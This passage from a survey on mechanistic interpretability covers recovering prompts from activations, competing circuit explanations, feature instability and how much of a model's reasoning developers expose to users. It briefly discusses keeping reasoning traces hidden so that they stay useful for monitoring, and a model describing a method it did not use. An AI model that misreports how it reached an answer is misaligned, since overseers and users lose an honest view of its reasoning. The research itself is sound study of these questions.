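Anyone who recovers a text this way can check it by running the model on the recovered text and comparing the resulting activations with the original ones. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones. This check distinguishes correct from incorrect results much more clearly than reconstruction error does for a natural language autoencoder's explanations.

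### What finite precision changes

The theorem treats activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round them. If the toy model kept only one decimal place, "green blue red" and "red blue red" would both produce an activation of 1.3 at the last position. Someone with the activations at every position could still tell the texts apart by the activation at the first position.

Von Strauss gives a condition under which rounding is safe. Suppose a vector has d entries and the rounding grid has step δ. Each entry moves by at most δ/2, so the whole vector moves by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors can't meet if each moves less than half the distance between them, so no texts collide if

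δ < m / √d

where m is the smallest distance between any two texts' vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per vector, so the step must be smaller than m/64.

Von Strauss tested this on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 100,000 texts. No two texts produced the same activations, either at the usual 16-bit precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the activations. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, which can still give different texts different activations.

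Some unusual texts have nearly identical vectors even without such coarse rounding. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model's information about position fades with distance, the last vectors of a text and of the same text with its last token repeated get arbitrarily close as the text grows. In Gemma 7B, the vectors for a row of ones and for the same row with an extra one were nearly indistinguishable at machine precision once the rows reached about 50 digits. If two texts' last vectors are identical once stored, the model has to give both texts the same next-token probabilities. In *TIDE* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model had very similar vectors through most of its layers for texts that differed by a single token, especially when that token was a number.

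These results are compatible with the theorem, because the difference between two vectors can be too small for a computer to store. They are also compatible with the collision tests, which used ordinary text and code with few such long repetitions.

### From activations to output probabilities

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, September 2026) extends the theorem from the last vector to the next-token probabilities. The unembedding and softmax are analytic too, so the same proof works if some choice of weights gives the two texts different probabilities, and the paper sketches such a choice. For a model with known weights, the exact probabilities for a single next token therefore identify the entire input in principle, with the same caveats about precision.

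A single sampled token reveals much less than the probabilities, but many samples together can reveal nearly as much. Hu and colleagues instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. On average, the original instruction makes the resulting numbers more likely than any other instruction does. Finding that instruction exactly would require searching all possible texts, so their method, SALVE, searches approximately. It produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best earlier method. The recovered instructions meant roughly the same as the originals but were worded differently.

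### Recoverable text and what the model does with it

If the last vector determines the text, it also determines every fact about the text, such as how many commas it contains or whether its seventh word is a verb. A powerful enough probe could decode any of these facts, even if the model never uses them.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, but the last vectors were all distinct, so they still contained information about which passage came before that ending. This information didn't change the predicted word, but it may have slightly changed the probabilities.

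One argument is that a probe's failure can't be due to missing information. This is right for activations at full precision, but it also makes a successful probe less informative. Since every fact about the text is present, success shows only that the fact is in a form the probe can read.

Recovering the text doesn't show what the model has computed from it either. SIPIT works on the first layer's activations as well as the last layer's, so it can succeed before the model has computed much. Someone who recovers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" knows the question, but still needs something like the swap experiments to tell whether the model has computed 21. For the same reason, the test for privileged information compares verbalizers with a model given only the text.

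### Solving for the weights

All these methods for recovering text need the weights. Now suppose somebody has recorded activations but doesn't have the weight file. Before applying ReLU, unit h1 of network A computes

z = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + b

Each recording of the inputs and the unit's pre-activation value z gives one equation in the three unknowns w1, w2 and b.

The inputs 0, 0 give z = 0, so b must be 0. The inputs 1, 1 give z = 2, so w1 + w2 must be 2. These two recordings determine the bias and the sum of the weights, but not the individual weights.

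| w1 | w2 | z on 0, 0 | z on 1, 1 | z on 1, 0 | z on 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

Also recording z for the input (2, 2) wouldn't help, because it would only give twice the sum of the weights. Recording z for the input (1, 0) would reveal both weights, since z would equal w1, and subtracting w1 from the sum would give w2.

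A unit with n inputs has n weights and a bias, so solving for all of them takes n + 1 recordings that each add a new equation. A unit that reads gpt-oss-20b's residual stream requires 2,881 recordings. Fewer recordings reveal how the weights act only along the directions that the inputs cover. Finding a model's width from its logits also depends on the number of independent recordings.

Weights are also hard to estimate along directions that the inputs barely cover. Suppose b is known to be 0 and the recorded inputs are (1, 1) and (1.01, 1). The two values of z then differ by 0.01 × w1. If each recorded value of z could be off by up to 0.01, the estimate of w1 could be off by up to 2, so a true weight of 1 could be estimated as anything from −1 to 3.

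This may be common in language models. Nikolaou and colleagues added each of 1,000 different tokens to the same text in GPT-2 small. The resulting vectors have 768 entries each, but their estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, was only 16 to 21, depending on the layer. The vectors may lie on a curved surface, so they could still cover more than 21 directions, but they probably cover many of them thinly. More varied texts would help cover those directions better.

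Recordings made after ReLU contain less information than recordings made before it. Unit h2 outputs 0 on the inputs 0, 0, which shows that its bias is at most 0 but not that it is −1.

All the weights in the table make h1 equal the number of ones on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the recordings support the claim that h1 counted the ones there. It may not count ones on other inputs, because weights of 5 and −3 would make it 5 on (1, 0). Similarly, a unit in a language model might respond strongly to a direction that never appeared in the recorded texts, and the recordings would be the same whether or not it did. Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition has a related limit because it fits its pieces to activations from typical text. Claims about other texts require examining the weights or running the model on those texts.

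## If every weight and activation is available, is there one correct explanation?

An explanation of how a network does a task is identifiable if the available evidence excludes every incompatible alternative. Someone who has all of the network's weights can calculate any activation and carry out any intervention, but under the tests that researchers commonly use, explanations usually aren't identifiable, even when the network has fewer than ten neurons.

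### Causal abstraction

Many of these tests come from the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, a simpler algorithm explains a network if someone can match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations so that changing a variable always affects the output in the same way as changing the matching activations.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, the kind of swap researchers used to identify the attention heads that carry an answer in GPT-2 small. A researcher copies an activation from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The researcher then does the same with the matching variable in the algorithm and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the two outputs agree.

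Network A, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, shows how this works. Here are two algorithms for the same task:

- Counting: count the ones, and subtract 2 if both inputs are 1.
- Logic: output 1 if at least one input is 1 but not both, and 0 otherwise.

In both algorithms, h2 matches the variable "both inputs are 1". The other unit, h1, matches the count in the counting algorithm and "at least one input is 1" in the logic algorithm.

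On the base input 0, 1, the network has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. On the source input 1, 1, it has h2 = 1. Copying that value into the base run gives an output of 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. The counting algorithm also outputs −1 after the same change, because it subtracts 2 from a count of 1. The logic algorithm outputs 0, because "both inputs are 1" is now true. The table shows this swap and two others.

| Base | Source | h1 from base, h2 from source | Network A | Counting | Logic |
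|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

There are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. The counting algorithm matches the network exactly on all 16, while the logic algorithm matches exactly on only 10. But if the researcher treats every output above 0.5 as a 1 and every other output as a 0, both algorithms match on all 16. The number of explanations that pass therefore depends on how closely the outputs have to agree. These two explanations are at least compatible, since anyone who knows the count also knows whether at least one input is 1.

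The test excludes some algorithms. Network B compares its inputs, so one of its units responds only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Network A can't be doing this, because both of its hidden units have the same values on (0, 1) as on (1, 0). However, as Davies and Khakzar point out, researchers can test only algorithms somebody has already thought of.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations pass such tests. They trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, then searched for explanations in two ways.

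One search covered every circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. It kept the circuits that made no errors when the rest of the network was removed. For each of these circuits, it listed the ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the neurons feeding into it. The other search started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables in every interchange intervention.

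| | One network | Another network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits without errors | 85 | 59 |
| Readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms that passed every interchange test | 2 | 4 |

In the first column, two algorithms passed the tests in 159 different placements, so the tests did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is.

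Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one of the 59 circuits. In half of them, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither". In the other half, the roles are swapped. Either neuron can be read both ways because each has a low value when both inputs are 1, a middle value when one is, and a high value when neither is. To read a neuron as a gate with two possible values, a researcher has to choose a cut-off. The neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off is below the middle value and "neither" if it is above.

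This conflict comes partly from the rule that each variable can have only two values. With three values, a researcher could avoid it by saying that both neurons track the number of ones. Two other readings differ even less, agreeing on every hidden neuron and disagreeing only about whether the output neuron ignores one of its inputs. The researchers also didn't require circuits to be as small as possible, so some of the 85 may contain others. The totals therefore overstate how many substantially different explanations there are, but they do show that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests.

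Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which gives some reason to hope that networks trained on many tasks have fewer explanations. But in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 circuits without errors.

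### The cost of searching a larger model

Nobody can list every possible circuit in a language model. Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, has 80,581 connections between its attention heads and feed-forward parts. A circuit can include or leave out each one, so the number of possible circuits has more than 24,000 digits. A cleverer search may not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, which found that circuit discovery problems are intrinsically hard to compute. Such results usually concern the worst case, so trained networks may or may not be easier.

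Researchers therefore approximate. One popular program, ACDC, tests the connections one at a time and drops each one whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Even this approximation took about 736 hours of GPU time in one study of five fairly small models. The resulting circuit can also depend heavily on the threshold and on how the researcher measures performance, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Other researchers are working on search methods with provable guarantees, which are the subject of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

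The order of removal can also affect which circuit the program finds. Suppose two pathways carry the same answer to the output and either is enough. If the program tests the left pathway first, removing it doesn't change the output, so the program drops it. The right pathway is now essential, so the program keeps it. Starting on the right would leave the left pathway instead. Either circuit works, but it shows only one of the network's two pathways.

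### Do different circuits do the same job?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how much such differences matter in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The model sees a sequence like A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to produce D. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each model for each of four levels of word frequency and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

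The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency level shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two circuits for different levels shared 36.6%. However, connections that ACDC chose for only one level improved accuracy on the other levels 81% to 97% as much as on that level. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of text recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that ACDC picked different samples from a family of circuits that do the same thing.

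To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on two rules: copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Circuits for one rule did not help with the other. This check is useful, but the two rules give different answers, so a circuit for one could easily fail on the other. Two mechanisms that reach the same answers in different ways, like networks A and B, could still both pass an accuracy test. The evidence is therefore stronger that the circuits do the same job than that they share one mechanism. Even the claim that they do the same job is only roughly right, since the largest model's circuits for common words reached 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, while its circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% on common ones.

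Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a less reassuring result on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to avoid repeating a name. The study kept the model and task fixed but varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method and the measure of performance. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

Mahale then summarised each circuit in a short statement like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Each statement gave the part of the network that mattered most and how widely the circuit was spread. Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next most common to a few components in the late layers.

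Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, statements only about layers still differed 27% of the time. Randomly chosen circuits of matching sizes differed 38% of the time, so the search produced more agreement than chance, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer.

Mahale's study measured something different from the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. Mahale still presents it as an answer to theirs, because its circuits were not interchangeable.

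| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The texts | The analyst's settings |
| Typical overlap between circuits | 37% to 59% in the four larger models | 4% |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's own accuracy in the four larger models | From about 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones |
| Main test | Does a circuit work on texts chosen for another? | Do two circuits get the same examples right? |

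For the last comparison, Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of examples and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. They will agree on 82% by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, so knowing where one circuit failed barely helped predict where another would.

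Bayat Makou and colleagues report higher agreement, 78% to 93%, in the four larger models, but this doesn't show that their circuits fail on the same examples. The circuits were right on average between 88% and 96% of the time, depending on the model, and unrelated errors at those rates would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%. The success of the shared connections is stronger evidence.

Low kappa doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. Many of Mahale's circuits were too small to do the task well, and two incomplete pieces of the same mechanism could fail on different examples. The results are compatible. An analyst who keeps the settings fixed can expect different circuits with similar performance, and one who changes the settings may get circuits that also perform differently. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on a Pythia model had not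 been run when the paper came out.

### Sparse features and the spaces they span

Circuits built from features instead of whole attention heads might be more consistent, but the features vary between training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as present in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

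On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features were stable, reappearing nearly every time, while a smaller group was unstable and almost never reappeared. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

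The unstable features weren't just noise, though. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so nothing matches by the researchers' rule. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one GPT-2 run lay in much the same subspace as those from another, although individual directions differed.

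This suggests that for some properties the right unit of explanation is a group of directions. A claim that the network represents something within a certain subspace may hold across runs even when a claim about one feature doesn't. However, the unstable features' subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's, so agreement about it is much less specific than agreement about a direction. The researchers also built artificial data from known features and found that autoencoders could recover the right subspace without recovering the features. So when a feature changes between runs, the network may still have a definite feature there. Researchers can train several autoencoders and give more weight to the features that recur, just as they can rerun a circuit search and keep the connections that most runs select.

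### Could a complete explanation be short?

All these studies try to explain one behaviour or one layer. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a complete explanation of a large model may not exist in a form that people could use. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and the commentary argues that nobody is likely to compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, the model could have been far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often the cases where a system is dangerous. The commentary recommends starting instead from patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule.

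This is a good argument against expecting one paragraph to explain everything, but it is less convincing against explanations of particular abilities. A paragraph can't hold a telephone directory, but it can explain how to look up a name. Similarly, a model's store of facts may be hard to compress even if the model retrieves them in a simple way. An explanation could also be much longer than a paragraph and still far shorter than a terabyte, and software could check one that is too long for a person to remember. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that fits typical text may still fail on rare inputs.

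Starting from larger patterns doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. A researcher still has to choose which direction or subspace to study, and the work on sparse autoencoders shows that this choice can depend on the training run.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view. They argue that a network that generalises must have learned regularities in its training data, so its internal structure contains an explanation that researchers can extract. They also argue that this ideal explanation is unique. They treat the separate claim that people could understand it as a conjecture on which the whole field depends.

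### Stricter tests and narrower purposes

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, a faithful explanation must predict the network's intermediate activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This would settle the earlier choice for network A in favor of the counting algorithm. On the input 1, 1, the counting algorithm correctly predicts h1 = 2, while the logic algorithm's variable has the value 1. But as an explanation reproduces more of the activations, it gets closer to being a copy of the network, so a strict test of this kind also needs some limit on the explanation's length.

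Méloux and colleagues consider several stricter rules. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron. They see more promise in applying causal abstraction in full, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

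Mahale proposes that auditors accept a claim only if nearly all the settings that a competent analyst could defend lead to it. Whoever files the explanation would list those settings. The study set the required share at 80% to 95%, and its most common claim reached 41%. This procedure shows when a claim depends on who did the analysis, but it doesn't identify the true explanation, since most settings could share a mistake.

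Another reply is that an explanation only has to serve a stated purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about a method for finding the activations that match a variable. Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that the method's interventions could switch on pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. Both sides can be right, because someone who only wants to change an output can use any explanation that makes the change work, while someone who wants to know why the model behaved as it did needs to know which pathway was active at the time.

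Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience, where researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades. They begin from the observation that every result depends partly on how somebody measured it. They then propose five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis, and check whether larger or smaller units explain the behaviour better.
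2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. After finding what the components do, find out how they depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across training runs and conditions, and use it to reconsider the original unit.

Their example for the third principle comes from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing properly, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region normally does. Language models have a similar complication, because later components can partly compensate when a researcher removes an attention head.

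For the fourth, they describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers silenced one half of the brain area involved, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity didn't recover in time. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers couldn't have learned by silencing only one half.

The principles help researchers see which step is missing from an argument. They don't include a standard for how much evidence is enough, so they don't guarantee a single explanation. But when there are several, the fifth principle suggests looking for what they agree on, which is sensible.

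### Claims that hold when several explanations fit

An explanation that fails is ruled out, even if many others pass. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas against one network, and 52 had no placement that passed. Their search assumed that variables correspond to certain groups of neurons, so some of the 52 might pass under a more flexible way of matching. For network A, the procedure that compares the inputs fails under every way of matching.

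Claims about the effect of a particular intervention also hold, as long as they include the method used. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed any one of their 75 circuits, the model's accuracy on the copying task fell to 0.44% or less. This result holds whichever circuit someone prefers, although a different method of removal might give a different number.

A claim shared by all the successful explanations is better supported than one that appears in only some. In the largest Pythia model, 25 attention heads had the pattern expected for copying: they attended to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. All 25 belonged to the part that appeared for every kind of text. The claim that the model copies by using heads that attend to that word is therefore much safer than a list of all the connections in one circuit. It could still be wrong if every search had the same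 flaw, so it is useful to compare different methods as well as repeated runs.

Claims that a component plays no part are among the least reliable. In the same model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a given frequency level, even though the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's texts. A connection's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

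## How far is the level a user sees a design choice?

People who have all of a network's weights and activations may still have to choose between explanations. Most users have neither, and what they can see depends on what the developer sends them.

*Thinking*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. If someone asks a chatbot this question, the model produces a reasoning trace, output probabilities at each step, and activations in every layer, as well as the answer, 21. The developer could show the user only the answer or any of these as well. It could also have another model summarise the trace, or let people download the weights and run the model themselves.

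The level a user sees is arguably a design choice, because computing something and displaying it are separate steps. Chatbots show mainly text because their makers built them that way, and the same computation could be displayed in other ways.

### Four tiers of access

Li, Ma and colleagues distinguish four tiers of what an observer can see. Each step away from the internal computation can remove or distort information.

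| Tier | What the observer sees | What this step can lose or add |
|---|---|---|
| I | Activations and the causal pathways through them | Starting point |
| II | The raw reasoning trace | Loses computation that the model never puts into words; may add a method that it didn't use |
| III | A summarised or filtered trace | Loses hedging, backtracking and self-correction; may add coherence or unsupported claims |
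| IV | The explanation in a product or report | May favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 is an example of something added at the second tier. Li, Ma and colleagues experimented only on the first two tiers, so the entries for the other two describe risks they did not measure.

The scheme has no separate place for output probabilities or weights, though having the weights gives access to everything in the first tier.

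### What developers showed in 2026

As of November 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API returns the raw reasoning trace. A programmer can choose among three displays, one still in testing. The table shows what each returns for the reasoning and the short progress updates that some models write while using tools.

| Setting | Reasoning | Progress updates |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted, the default on recent models | Nothing readable | Nothing readable |
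| Updates | Nothing readable | A summary |
| Summarised | A summary | A summary |

A different model writes the summaries, so a summary could contain a mistake that isn't in the trace. Under all three settings, the API also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, and programmers send it back when the model needs it to continue. The customer pays for the whole trace and stores a copy, but can't read it. On several models, the API may refuse a request that tries to get the model to write its internal reasoning in the answer.

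Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. According to an October 2025 version of its *Extended thinking* documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while customers who wanted the same from Claude 4 models had to contact the sales team.

OpenAI also withholds the raw trace. Its *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, says programmers can request a summary of the trace, though they may have to verify their organisation first. They can also see how many tokens the model used for reasoning. *Using GPT-6* adds that programmers can't get log-probabilities while reasoning is on. Reasoning can't be turned off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so users of these models can't get output probabilities.

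The same company makes the opposite choice for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells people who host the model to return the raw trace by default, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models don't offer this. Someone who runs gpt-oss can also record its logits and activations. This contrast is good evidence that the level a user sees is a design choice, because both kinds of model write a trace and only the terms of access differ.

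The documentation gives short reasons for withholding the trace. Anthropic says summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says OpenAI shows only summaries "for safety". Anthropic recommends omitting even the summary when a product doesn't display it, because the answer then starts arriving sooner.

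OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its o1 model. It cited competitive advantage and user experience, and also argued that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the developer doesn't train it to look acceptable. Such a trace may contain things the company doesn't want users to read. If this is right, hiding the trace from users could help keep it informative for the company's monitors, but users then have to trust the company to do the monitoring.

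### Instruments for a chatbot

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, proposed showing users something closer to the first tier. They argued that a chatbot should have a dashboard that reports its internal state during the conversation, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They expected the network's representations of the user (the User Model) and of itself (the System Model) to matter in almost every product.

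Their example of a User Model comes from Portuguese, in which speakers often have to choose a gender for the person they address. ChatGPT used masculine forms with a user who wanted help choosing formal clothes, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. In English, the same assumption might affect the advice without appearing in the grammar. For the System Model, a light might show whether the chatbot is writing fiction or reporting facts.

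Viégas and Wattenberg thought that even an unstable display could help. On a Tesla's screen, the surrounding cars sometimes jump between lanes while the Tesla waits at a traffic light, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. Similarly, a user who saw a reading flicker between "adult" and "child" would know to give their age. Viégas and Wattenberg also warned that some accurate readings may be better left out, such as a coding assistant's low estimate of a programmer's skill. They presented all this as speculation. They had run no user studies and had no specific evidence that large models contained either representation.

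### A dashboard that people tried

A year later, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described TalkTuner, a prototype version of the User Model display for LLaMa2Chat-13B. It shows the model's apparent estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat. The user can also set an attribute and have the chatbot answer again.

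The researchers used two language models to generate conversations with imaginary users whose attributes they had specified. They then trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat's activations. To get a reading, the software adds text such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and applies the probe to the activation at the last token of that text.

A second set of probes reads the last token of the user's own message. The researchers used these "control probes" to change the model's behaviour, by adding the probe's direction v to the activation h in ten of the middle and later layers:

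h′ = h + 8v

For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute, and steered it toward two contrasting kinds of user. They counted the steering as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which user.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
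| Accuracy of the control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Successful changes with the reading probes' directions | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Successful changes with the control probes' directions | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The directions that gave the best readings weren't the best for changing the answers, so the gauge and the control for the same attribute use different directions, although the screen presents them as one thing. The accuracy of the control probes also shows that the attributes could be decoded without the added sentence, which might itself have prompted the model to infer them.

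Steering had effects that a user would be unlikely to guess from a single answer. The chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. When the researchers set the socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below its accuracy on the artificial conversations. Across all messages, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, though some of this gap may be due to chance because there were so few people.

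The dashboard's reading of a user can be factually wrong and still show correctly how the model is treating them. One man saw that the dashboard had classified him as female, and the chatbot was recommending dresses. For someone trying to understand the chatbot's advice, a reading is more useful if it matches the model's behaviour than if it matches the facts about them.

Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. When one lowered the socioeconomic status setting, a ten-day trip to the Maldives became an eight-day trip. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, which reduced her trust in the chatbot. Ten participants said their trust depended on whether the readings about them were correct. Seven worried about privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's assumptions. Most participants were students or researchers with scientific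 or technical backgrounds, so other users may react differently.

A display alone may not change what people do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people designed a chatbot and talked to it, some of them with a visualisation of its internal state. Those who saw the visualisation wrote 1.64 different prompts on average and the others 1.58, a difference well within chance. The two groups also sent similar numbers of messages. These counts give no sign that the display led people to revise their chatbots more, though they don't measure whether it improved anyone's understanding.

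### Interfaces for working with representations

The designer Linus Lee wants people to use a model's internal representations as tools, not only to check for problems. In *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), he argued that a prompt is a coarse control because nobody can smoothly turn one aspect of it up or down. He compared the missing control to the computer file, which users can move, copy and sort without knowing how the disk stores it.

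Synthesizers became possible once people could split sounds into waves and put them back together. *Synthesizer for thought* (2024) proposes doing the same to writing, using features from a neural network in place of waves. A reader could colour a long document by how strongly each passage activates a feature, as the essay does with the opening of *Moby-Dick* and a feature for water. A writer could raise or lower features for tone or technical detail, as a music producer adjusts the tracks of a song.

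His own example shows how imprecise this can be. He added a feature for discussions about parenthood to the sentence "A synthesizer produces music very differently than an acoustic instrument" and got "A parent often produces music differently from their children." The new sentence is about parents, but it no longer mentions the synthesizer or the acoustic instrument. A writer can judge such an edit by reading it, so the feature doesn't need to describe the network faithfully.

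Benabdallah (2026) argues in *Interpretative Interfaces* that people understand a system better by handling it than by receiving explanations, which tend to close off further questions. She wants users to annotate a model much as medieval readers wrote comments in the margins of manuscripts. They would choose a token, follow its vector through the layers on a two-dimensional map, and write notes on the changes they find meaningful. The prototype uses the smallest GPT-2 model and is at the design stage, so there are no results from users yet.

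Any two-dimensional map of GPT-2's vectors leaves out most of the information in them. If a map shows only the first two entries of three-dimensional vectors, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) appear at the same point. Benabdallah accepts that every display is an interpretation and plans to offer several. Offering several makes users less likely to mistake one map for the network, but a note on a map is still a hypothesis until someone tests it with an intervention.

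People without technical training can carry out such interventions. In *PatchLens* (2026), participants with no formal background in AI used the logit lens on a 70-billion-parameter model and copied activations from one run into another. They reported trouble with the controls, while people who used a more conventional teaching tool reported trouble with its terminology. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) found that users preferred displays they could explore to static ones. Their system uses another AI model to describe the diagrams in sentences, which makes them easier to read but adds another source of error.

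### Training decides what there is to show

All these displays take the trained network as given. Developers also make choices during training that affect how readable each level will be.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections for a person to follow. The circuits for a set of simple Python tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

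One circuit in the sparse models closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early layer detects a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching one. This circuit is easy to follow, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

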